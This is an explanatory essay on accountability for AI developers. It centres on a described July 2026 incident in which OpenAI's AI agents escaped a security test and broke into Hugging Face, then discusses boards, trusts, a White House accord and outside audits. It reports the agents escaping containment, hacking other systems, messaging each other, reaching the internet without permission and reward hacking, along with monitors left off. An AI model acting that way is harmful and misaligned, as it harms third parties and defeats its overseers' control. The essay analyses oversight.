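# Who should hold AI developers accountable for harms to society

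## What accountability means and which harms are at issue

Accountability means that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. A forum is a person or body, such as a court or a board, that can question the actor, judge it and bring about consequences. Developers, the companies that train AI models, already answer to customers and shareholders much as other businesses do. People disagree about whether that is enough, because AI systems can harm people who never used them and because the technology may change whole economies. The other possible forums are independent auditors, courts, regulators and the people affected. An incident in July 2026 involved nearly all of them.

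### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, with little human direction. They got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

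The known damage was limited. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company had to rebuild the machines involved. It found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, which many other organisations build on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained credentials to the company's messaging platform and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud platform Modal and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

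The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and went to law enforcement. OpenAI staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its part the next day. The delay could also be counted from late May, when a team inside OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what those signs meant.

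The first demands for answers came from people who knew OpenAI. Helen Toner, a former board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder who has since left, both wanted a much fuller account (Emily Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On 10 August, 29 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency (Office of Attorney General Dave Sunday, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, began another investigation. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach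 of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) also covers a request from the Democrat Chris Van Hollen for federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about OpenAI's models. By October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and its rival Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

So a great many people asked. Whether OpenAI was accountable to any of them depends on what the word means.

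### Bovens's seven elements

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted to find out whether the institutions of the European Union answered to anybody. He complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", used for openness, fairness, efficiency and much else. In that broad sense "accountable" is a word of praise, and no one can check whether it applies. Bovens therefore proposed a narrow sense with seven elements. There must be (1) a relationship between an actor and a forum and (2) a duty on the actor, which has to (3) give reasons for (4) what it has itself done. The forum must be able to (5) put questions and (6) reach a verdict, and (7) consequences for the actor must be possible. Bovens wrote about public bodies,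 but the definition is not restricted to government.

An accountability relationship requires a known actor, and for five days the actor was unknown. When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it, or even whether the model was commercial or free for anyone to download. It found out because OpenAI came forward. OpenAI then had too many forums to answer to, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum wants different information and applies its own standard of good conduct.

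The obligation was weaker than the number of letters suggests. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers (those that build the most capable general-purpose models) to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. An official of that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Letters from members of Congress are requests and, unlike subpoenas, are not legally binding. Bovens does accept informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so OpenAI's promise in July to publish a technical report counts to some extent. But a company that sets its own obligation also decides how far it extends. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had redacted many important details. Axios also described the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research,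 two AI safety organisations, as incomplete and limited in scope. In the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), the Democratic senator suggested that OpenAI itself may have restricted the outside audit.

In late July, Hugging Face published a long report on the break-in, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published a far fuller report in August, in which it justified reducing the safeguards on the grounds that it wanted to learn what the models were capable of.

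Much of that report, though, describes what the agents did, while Bovens's definition concerns the conduct of the actor, which here is OpenAI. The company made some damaging admissions about its own conduct. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. By its own estimate, the version of the monitors it used in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Many of the House members' questions were about the company's conduct, including who had classified the models' level of risk, whether anybody had warned the company beforehand, and which internal rules governed the decision to tell outsiders.

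That letter contained 23 numbered questions, with answers due on 24 August, and Hawley sent 16 more, due on 1 October. At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on. In September, a spokesman responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the published report. Hawley called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", while Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent", as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. These judgements are compatible, because a company can be careless without meaning any harm.

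The seventh element is consequences. OpenAI paused part of its training work, moved staff to security, and in late August still had its largest planned training run on hold, at what it described as significant cost. Those costs were real, but OpenAI chose them, and in Bovens's sense the actor must face something that others can bring about. The investigations could lead to that, and so could new legislation. Blumenthal cited the incident in support of a bill he and Hawley had introduced the year before, which would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying advanced systems. Bovens also counts bad publicity as a consequence, and on that generous reading the incident satisfies all seven elements. If publicity matters little to a company of OpenAI's size, however, the seventh element was mostly a prospect.

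### Why openness is not enough

Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability. Openness gives a forum information, which few forums could work without, but it does not create the forum. If OpenAI had published every log unredacted, anybody could have read them, but nobody in particular would have had the task of reading them, questioning the company and reaching a verdict.

The insistence on consequences is more controversial. Some scholars hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who disagree, because without the possibility of sanctions the actor is engaged in what he calls "non-committal provision of information", which can stop when the questions become unpleasant. He requires only that consequences be possible, so a forum that hears an account and approves of it has still held the actor to account. He prefers the word "consequences"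 to "sanctions", partly because forums can also reward, and partly because some bodies, like the ombudsman in many countries, cannot penalise anybody but still often obtain redress. The body that judges the actor need not be the one that imposes the consequences. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Accountability in this sense is retrospective, because an actor answers for something it has already done. For that reason, Bovens distinguishes it from consultation and participation, which inform decisions before they are made. The definition also makes it doubtful whether technical assurance, meaning evidence from tests or inspection that a system or company meets a stated safety standard, counts as accountability. Accountability can still help prevent harm, since an actor that expects hard questions later has a reason to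 behave differently now. That reason is weak where the harm is so large, or so hard to trace, that the actor doubts anyone will ever ask those questions.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim because it had its own security staff, could say what it had lost, and could complain to the police. Many harms from AI have no victim of this kind. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Beyond the Individual* (2021), distinguishes three kinds of harm by whose interest the AI system sets back.

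Individual harm falls on an identifiable person. For example, a man loses his liberty, and perhaps his job, when police arrest him because facial recognition software matched his face to someone else's. Collective harm falls on a group. If the software makes more mistakes with darker skin, everyone with darker skin faces a higher risk of a false match, including people the police never stop. Societal harm damages an interest that all members of a society share, and it exceeds the sum of their separate losses. Fabricated recordings that destroy trust in an election also harm voters who never heard them and voters whose candidate won.

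The distinction affects the choice of forum. Courts ordinarily require a claimant who can show a loss. With societal harm there may be no such person, because people may not know that an AI system was involved, each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit, and some may have gained in the short run. Smuha takes environmental law as a model because a polluted river raises the same difficulty and legislators have found ways for public bodies and citizens to act on behalf of a shared good.

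In the July incident, the individual harm fell on Hugging Face and on Modal's customer. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, a small burden on a large group. The harm to society is harder to define. The public has an interest in developers being able to contain the systems they test, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". If the agents had altered popular public models, the damage could have spread to organisations that had never dealt with OpenAI. That did not happen, so the harm to society was mainly a risk, which nobody can bill for.

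Transformative AI lies at the far end of this range. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify without resembling a human mind or matching people at everything. Change on this scale complicates accountability because it could set back the interests of millions of people without any malfunction. A translator who loses her livelihood to a system that works exactly as its developer intended cannot blame a defect, and the change that hurts her may benefit others. "Harm" may not be the right word for her loss, but somebody's decisions fairly clearly led to it.

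### Four barriers to finding who is responsible

In computing, people have long been able to escape responsibility even for obvious harms. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four ways this happens in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss and Benjamin Laufer, updates all four for machine learning, the technique of fitting a system to data, and draws on Bovens's idea of an actor who answers to a forum.

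The first barrier is the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all contributed, and no single contribution looked like the cause. In 1996, most of the people who contributed to a system worked for a few organisations. Cooper and colleagues observe that a machine-learning system now combines datasets, software tools and pre-trained models from many sources, whose makers may not know of one another.

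Bovens, writing about the same problem in government, lists four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold to account the organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He thinks the individual approach is the fairest and holding every member to account is the hardest to defend. But the individual approach requires knowledge that outsiders seldom have. No outsider could have addressed the OpenAI staff who saw the warning signs in May. The members of Congress who wrote to the company addressed Altman, and the trade commission subpoenaed the company.

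Bugs are the next barrier to accountability. Programmers say, with some truth, that all software contains errors, which makes it easy to treat any particular error as bad luck. Machine learning makes this even easier because its outputs are statistical, so a developer can present a wrong answer as part of an expected error rate rather than as somebody's mistake. For example, OpenAI's report on the incident lists reward hacking, in which a system scores well by unintended means, among the causes, and correctly notes that researchers were already documenting it a decade ago. But a developer can plan for a failure it has known about for ten years, and the House members asked whether OpenAI had done so.

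Nissenbaum's third barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. In the 1990s, clerks blamed the computer for wrong bills. A system that writes sentences and pursues goals is a much more convincing scapegoat. OpenAI wrote that its agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed", which is accurate. Its critics also wrote about the agents as the culprits, and Blumenthal's letter dwells on agents that went rogue and worried about getting caught. But people decided to lower the safeguards, leave the monitors off and restart the tests after the trouble of 5 July. The best evidence that these decisions mattered comes from OpenAI, which later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT and found that this could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

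The last item on the list is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed full property rights in their programs while their licences disclaimed responsibility for what the programs did. AI developers have continued this practice, and trade secrecy adds to the problem because the owner of a model usually also holds the evidence about it. In August the House members were still asking OpenAI to release the logs of the incident.

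These barriers grow with the number of companies involved. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft letters to patients, and one letter gives the wrong dose of a drug. The developer trained the model and chose which tests to run, but did not know about this hospital. The cloud host supplied the computers and could have cut off the service, but usually does not look at what its customers run. The hospital is the deployer, the body that puts a model to use in a product or service. It wrote the instructions and decided how carefully staff should check the letters, but it cannot look inside the model. The nurse, as the user, sent the letter, but had forty others to send that morning. All four had some control over the outcome, and each can truthfully say that another had more.

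The July incident was simple by comparison, because OpenAI trained the models, deployed them and set them their task. Even so, other parties were involved. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had obtained from a supplier and in Hugging Face's own systems, and they used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. None of this shifts much blame, since a weakness in a system does not excuse breaking into it, but a defence lawyer would raise all of it.

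### Who is entitled to hold the powerful to account

Bovens's definition identifies existing accountability relations but doesn't specify who ought to be the forum. Political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane describe two general answers in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). Under the delegation model, the powerful are accountable to those who entrusted them with power. Under the participation model, they are accountable to those affected by their actions.

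In a working democracy, the delegation and participation models give nearly the same answer, because voters both confer power on a government and live under its decisions. Elsewhere the answers differ. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2004), the working paper that preceded the article, uses the World Bank as an example. Governments created and fund the Bank, so on the delegation model it answers to them, and above all to the United States. Its loans affect poor people in borrowing countries, so on the participation model it answers to those people. A policy that satisfies the US Treasury may fail the borrowers, and critics can then object that the Bank is accountable to the wrong people, however fully it answers to the governments that fund it.

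AI developers are a harder case for both models. Nobody delegated to OpenAI the power to build systems that can break into other companies. Grant and Keohane argue that multinational firms in general came into being without authorisation from any body that represents the world's people. A firm's investors did entrust it with money, but they have little reason to object to conduct that benefits the firm and harms outsiders. Under the participation model, too many people would have a claim. Grant and Keohane remark that if everyone affected by a decision had a right to take part in it, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. Transformative AI would affect almost everybody, and no institution exists through which everybody could speak.

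Grant and Keohane concluded that people who want to restrain power should look beyond elections, and described seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Carried over to AI developers, they look like this:

| Mechanism | Who holds to account | What the actor stands to lose | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the organisation | Career prospects | The board and senior managers |
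| Supervisory | States | Freedom to act, or office | Regulators |
| Fiscal | Funders | Part of the budget | Major investors and government customers |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from authority to liberty | Lawsuits and prosecutions |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Cheap capital and sales | Shareholders, lenders and subscribers |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Cooperation and support | Outside evaluators and rival developers |
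| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Standing and prestige | Press, campaigners and the people affected |

On this account, five groups can claim the right to hold AI developers accountable, but their claims differ in strength. A company's board works through hierarchy, and its investors add financial pressure. The board's authority is delegated, but by a small group with an interest in the firm's success. Courts and regulators have a stronger claim, since the public delegated power to the state and the state can compel an answer. Independent auditors come closest to the peer mechanism. Grant and Keohane's example is a certification body that settled a dispute between Greenpeace and the oil company Shell over how much oil remained on the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy in the North Sea, and broadly confirmed Shell's figure. An auditor's authority comes from others,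 however, and depends a good deal on who hired it. The people affected have the strongest claim under the participation model, but in most places they have the weakest means of enforcing it, which is pressure on the developer's reputation.

Firms are harder to hold accountable globally than in their home countries. At home they face supervision and law, Grant and Keohane write, but without effective international regulation, only markets and reputation restrain them globally, and these have the most effect on firms with a consumer brand to protect. OpenAI has such a brand, but a developer that sells mainly to other businesses has less to fear from a boycott. The members of Congress and state attorneys general who questioned OpenAI answer to American voters, who are a small minority of the people transformative AI would affect.

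## Accountability through company boards, policies and pledges

The best reason for letting companies govern themselves is that they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Only people inside OpenAI, for example, could have noticed the warning signs of May 2026. Companies can also move faster than legislatures. OpenAI paused part of its training work within weeks of the break-in, while the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a year earlier had still not become law. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so a rule written for one model may be out of date before it takes effect.

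Companies also have their own reasons to be careful, since a bad reputation can lose them customers, staff and capital. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House in September that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

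But the evidence for this pressure is thin. Basu also mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, about ten weeks after the break-in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had struggled relative to OpenAI between July and September, and attributed this mainly to the quality of the models (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It is hard to see any sign that customers were punishing OpenAI. Perhaps they had no supplier with a better record to turn to, since Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

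The argument from knowledge is also incomplete, because an engineer's knowledge may never reach anyone who acts on it. In September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Many of the measures described below are meant to get such warnings to people who can stop the work.

### Safety frameworks and internal audit

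A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. The company picks a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. If a new model reaches that threshold in testing, the company must add stronger safeguards before going further. Gomez and colleagues note that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the companies' frameworks.

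Company policies and pledges make a developer accountable to its own management, and above that to its board. The developer chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. A published framework still gives outsiders a standard for judging the company that it can't easily call unfair.

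Somebody has to check that staff follow the framework, and in most large companies internal audit would do this. Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report directly to the board, not to the managers they audit. Banks and listed companies have had them for decades. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which internal auditors could work in an AI company, and the July incident shows what they might have caught at each level.

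At the model level, auditors check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they are supposed to. At the system level, they check whether logging, access controls and monitoring work in live operation. A system-level audit could have found that OpenAI had monitors it was not running on its hacking tests. At the governance level, auditors trace whether a warning reaches someone with the authority to stop the work. This escalation failed in May and again on 5 July.

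Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer because committees and reporting lines change slowly. Employees can examine sensitive code with less risk of a leak, but outside auditors are more independent, so Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists.

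The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking how they manage the largest risks and to have the results reported to the board, though they need not set up an internal audit department. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that checks at frontier developers went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover how the companies were run. They also report a concern that an auditor may not be able to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. That depends largely on the board, because reporting to directors gives an auditor little protection if the directors defer to the chief executive.

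### Who can remove the directors

The board comes closest of any body inside a company to meeting Bovens's definition of accountability. It can demand an explanation from the chief executive, judge that explanation and dismiss them. Some boards give this work to a safety committee, a few directors who follow safety closely and report to the full board.

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had voted against him. The board had the legal authority to fire Altman, but it could not run the company without the employees and investors who sided with him. OpenAI has since adopted a structure meant to give its mission more weight against profit, and Anthropic already had one.

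Both are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, says its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But Delaware law, which governs the company, lets only stockholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance, so the people affected have no means of enforcing the duty. Anthropic has acknowledged that this corporate structure allows directors to weigh the public interest without making them directly accountable for doing so.

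Its remedy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can generally remove them. It kept that power when Anthropic became a listed company; Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of the share sale on 20 November. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats.

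Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9% of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Their votes are decisive only if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share. Large partners such as Amazon and Google hold stock with no general vote. This structure protects the company from investors who would trade safety for quick profits, but it also means that investors who think the company is reckless can do little except sell.

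The trust, then, is the main check on the founders, and its own position has some weaknesses:

- Existing trustees choose new ones, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's 2023 account describes the body as a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose and not named beneficiaries (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take neglectful trustees to court, but humanity cannot.
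- The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. Trustees can advise, and they can replace directors.
- An empty seat matters. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four places on the board, which left its directors level with the other three, and the chief executive had the casting vote (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*).
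- Others may be able to override it. In June, Fortune (2026) described a power of termination held by a supermajority of investors. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of shares, vote with them.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees are the right people for the job, calling the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four in office in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They could certainly recognise a badly run institution, but they would probably need an auditor to tell them if a safety test was badly designed.

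OpenAI is overseen by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, rather than a trust like Anthropic's. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which the Foundation controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed on certain terms not to oppose the change. The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. On matters of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, and the company must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

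On paper the Foundation is stronger than Anthropic's trust, because it controls the whole board and two attorneys general can go to court to enforce the arrangement. Its weakness is that the same people may sit on both boards. The terms required only two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board, and allowed a year to arrange this. Directors could therefore approve a decision for the company and then review it for the Foundation. The power to halt releases is also poorly suited to incidents like the one in July, when most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The terms may also change, and a critic interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them because its structure was getting in the way of a share sale.

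### The White House accord

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. A joint pledge by competitors reduces this problem, and the White House obtained one in the autumn.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino, the executives were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). The accord is about a page long and calls for four layers of control. It contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force,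 with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the details.

| Layer | What the company undertakes | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into systems | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
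| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

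The fourth layer is the most useful addition because it names a forum inside each company and gives it sources of information other than the chief executive. A committee is no guarantee, though, since the OpenAI Foundation already had one for safety and security in May and managers still missed what the warning signs meant. The committees will also vary in independence. Anthropic, for example, is a "controlled company" on the Nasdaq exchange, a status that exempts a firm from some of the usual rules about independent directors.

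The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" while telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A company that hires no auditor by December 31 will have broken its promise to the president. He could show his displeasure, but the accord doesn't require him to. The auditors' reports go to the company's own directors, who decide what to do about them. Similar promises have a mixed record when nobody can enforce them.

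The signatories and their hosts disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The text leaves open whether the four layers could later become law. If they did, the companies would already have the staff and committees in place, which is a fair argument for starting with a pledge.

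### Whose interests a board must serve

The main objection to these measures is that a board owes its duties to the company and its investors. Hugging Face, for example, cannot elect, question or dismiss a director of OpenAI. If a developer's AI agents damage somebody else's servers and the developer loses nothing, the directors of an ordinary company may have breached no legal duty. Public benefit status and mission trusts allow directors to consider outsiders' interests, and may put people on the board who care about them, but outsiders still have to rely on the directors' goodwill.

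Martin Petrin, a scholar of corporate law, argues in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) that a company's liability to outsiders also affects its directors. If a court makes a company pay someone its AI system has harmed, the company takes a loss, and shareholders can then sue the directors on the company's behalf for having let it happen. A board that wants to avoid such a suit has to consider people it otherwise owes nothing.

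Under Delaware's 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors must set up a system for learning about serious risks and must not ignore what they learn from it. Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to show that the directors "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, Delaware's supreme court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for an ice cream company. Petrin thinks courts may treat AI in the same way where it is central to the business, though none had yet done so. A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that containing its models is not central to its business.

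Directors also find it harder to defend themselves after a warning. When a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the boards of Meta and YouTube's parent, Alphabet, would do about the verdict, since Delaware law does not let directors ignore such red flags. The July incident was a red flag for every frontier developer, so the next board whose models escape from a test will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

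This is a good reply, but it holds only where outsiders can hold the company liable. Any damages from a shareholder suit go to the company, so the person who was harmed gets nothing and must win a separate case. If no outsider can win, as with the translator whose job disappears because a system works as intended, the company has no loss to recover from its directors. Petrin also expects that, as AI takes over more of the decisions inside companies, managers' personal fault may matter much less and liability may rest on the company as a whole. Directors would then face less personal risk, and lawsuits would concern them mainly as a cost to the business.

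## Accountability through independent auditors

Unlike a company's directors, outsiders usually can't question the people who built a model, so they have to judge a developer by what it chooses to publish. An independent auditor with access to the company's secrets could check on their behalf. The one-page White House accord promises such auditors but is too short to explain how an audit should work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more detailed plan. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits.

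### The case for outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues start from the limits of transparency, writing that in frontier AI "many safety- and security-relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expert interpretation". A developer that published exactly how it tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon might teach somebody how to build one. Publishing the details of safeguards also helps people who want to break them, and publishing the details of training helps competitors. Even with all this information, most readers would lack the expertise to tell whether a test was good.

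The developer's own staff have the access and expertise to evaluate a model, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Managers may press a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early, and a close-knit team may talk itself out of its doubts. Brundage and colleagues describe internal review as companies "checking their own homework" and say that its record in other industries justifies outsiders' distrust.

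The evidence that outside scrutiny helps is encouraging but narrow. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But those were mostly tests of models, and Brundage and colleagues concede that full audits of frontier developers did not yet exist when they wrote. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows.

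Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the auditing to private bodies, both commercial and non-profit, with governments setting minimum standards and punishing negligent auditors. Governments find it hard to hire and keep enough specialists, and they adapt slowly. Brundage and colleagues also see a danger in giving any single institution, including the state, too much power over AI.

### How an audit would work

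The auditor and the company first agree on the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each one, the auditor checks whether the company's claims are true and compares the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

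The audit covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Auditors who examined only ChatGPT would have had no reason to look at the research model behind most of the July break-in. But the framework leaves out economic transformation and the gradual loss of human skills, so a developer could pass every audit of this kind while its products put thousands of translators out of work. Brundage and colleagues don't object to auditing for these effects, but they designed the framework for harms directly traceable to a company's action or inaction.

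Depending on the scope of the audit, the auditor may need to see the model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing some of those arrangements. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a non-disclosure agreement. An AI system might summarise material that the company won't show to outsiders.

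With that access, auditors run their own tests and choose their own measures, because a company could otherwise choose tests it will pass. Brundage and colleagues model this on penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a client's systems to find weaknesses that aren't on any checklist. Auditors also interview staff. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An auditor who interviewed the right team at OpenAI in June could have learned of the warning signs from May.

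The auditor writes a report in a standard form, which gives the scope of the audit, the conclusions, how much confidence they deserve and the reasons for them. The company can correct factual errors but should have no influence over the verdict. The board, senior executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full text, while the public may get a summary or a redacted version.

Finally, developers change their models constantly, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Each report should therefore list the conditions under which it holds and expire when they no longer do. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, covered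 the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its assessment period ended on 16 March, about ten weeks before the first warning signs at OpenAI.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same conclusion may deserve very different amounts of trust. An auditor who read what the company supplied knows less than one who searched its records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor checked:

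| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, much of it supplied by the company | That this information is accurate and complete | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties claimed for it | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and more of the company as a whole | Fewer of the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks, as well as how its systems behave | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
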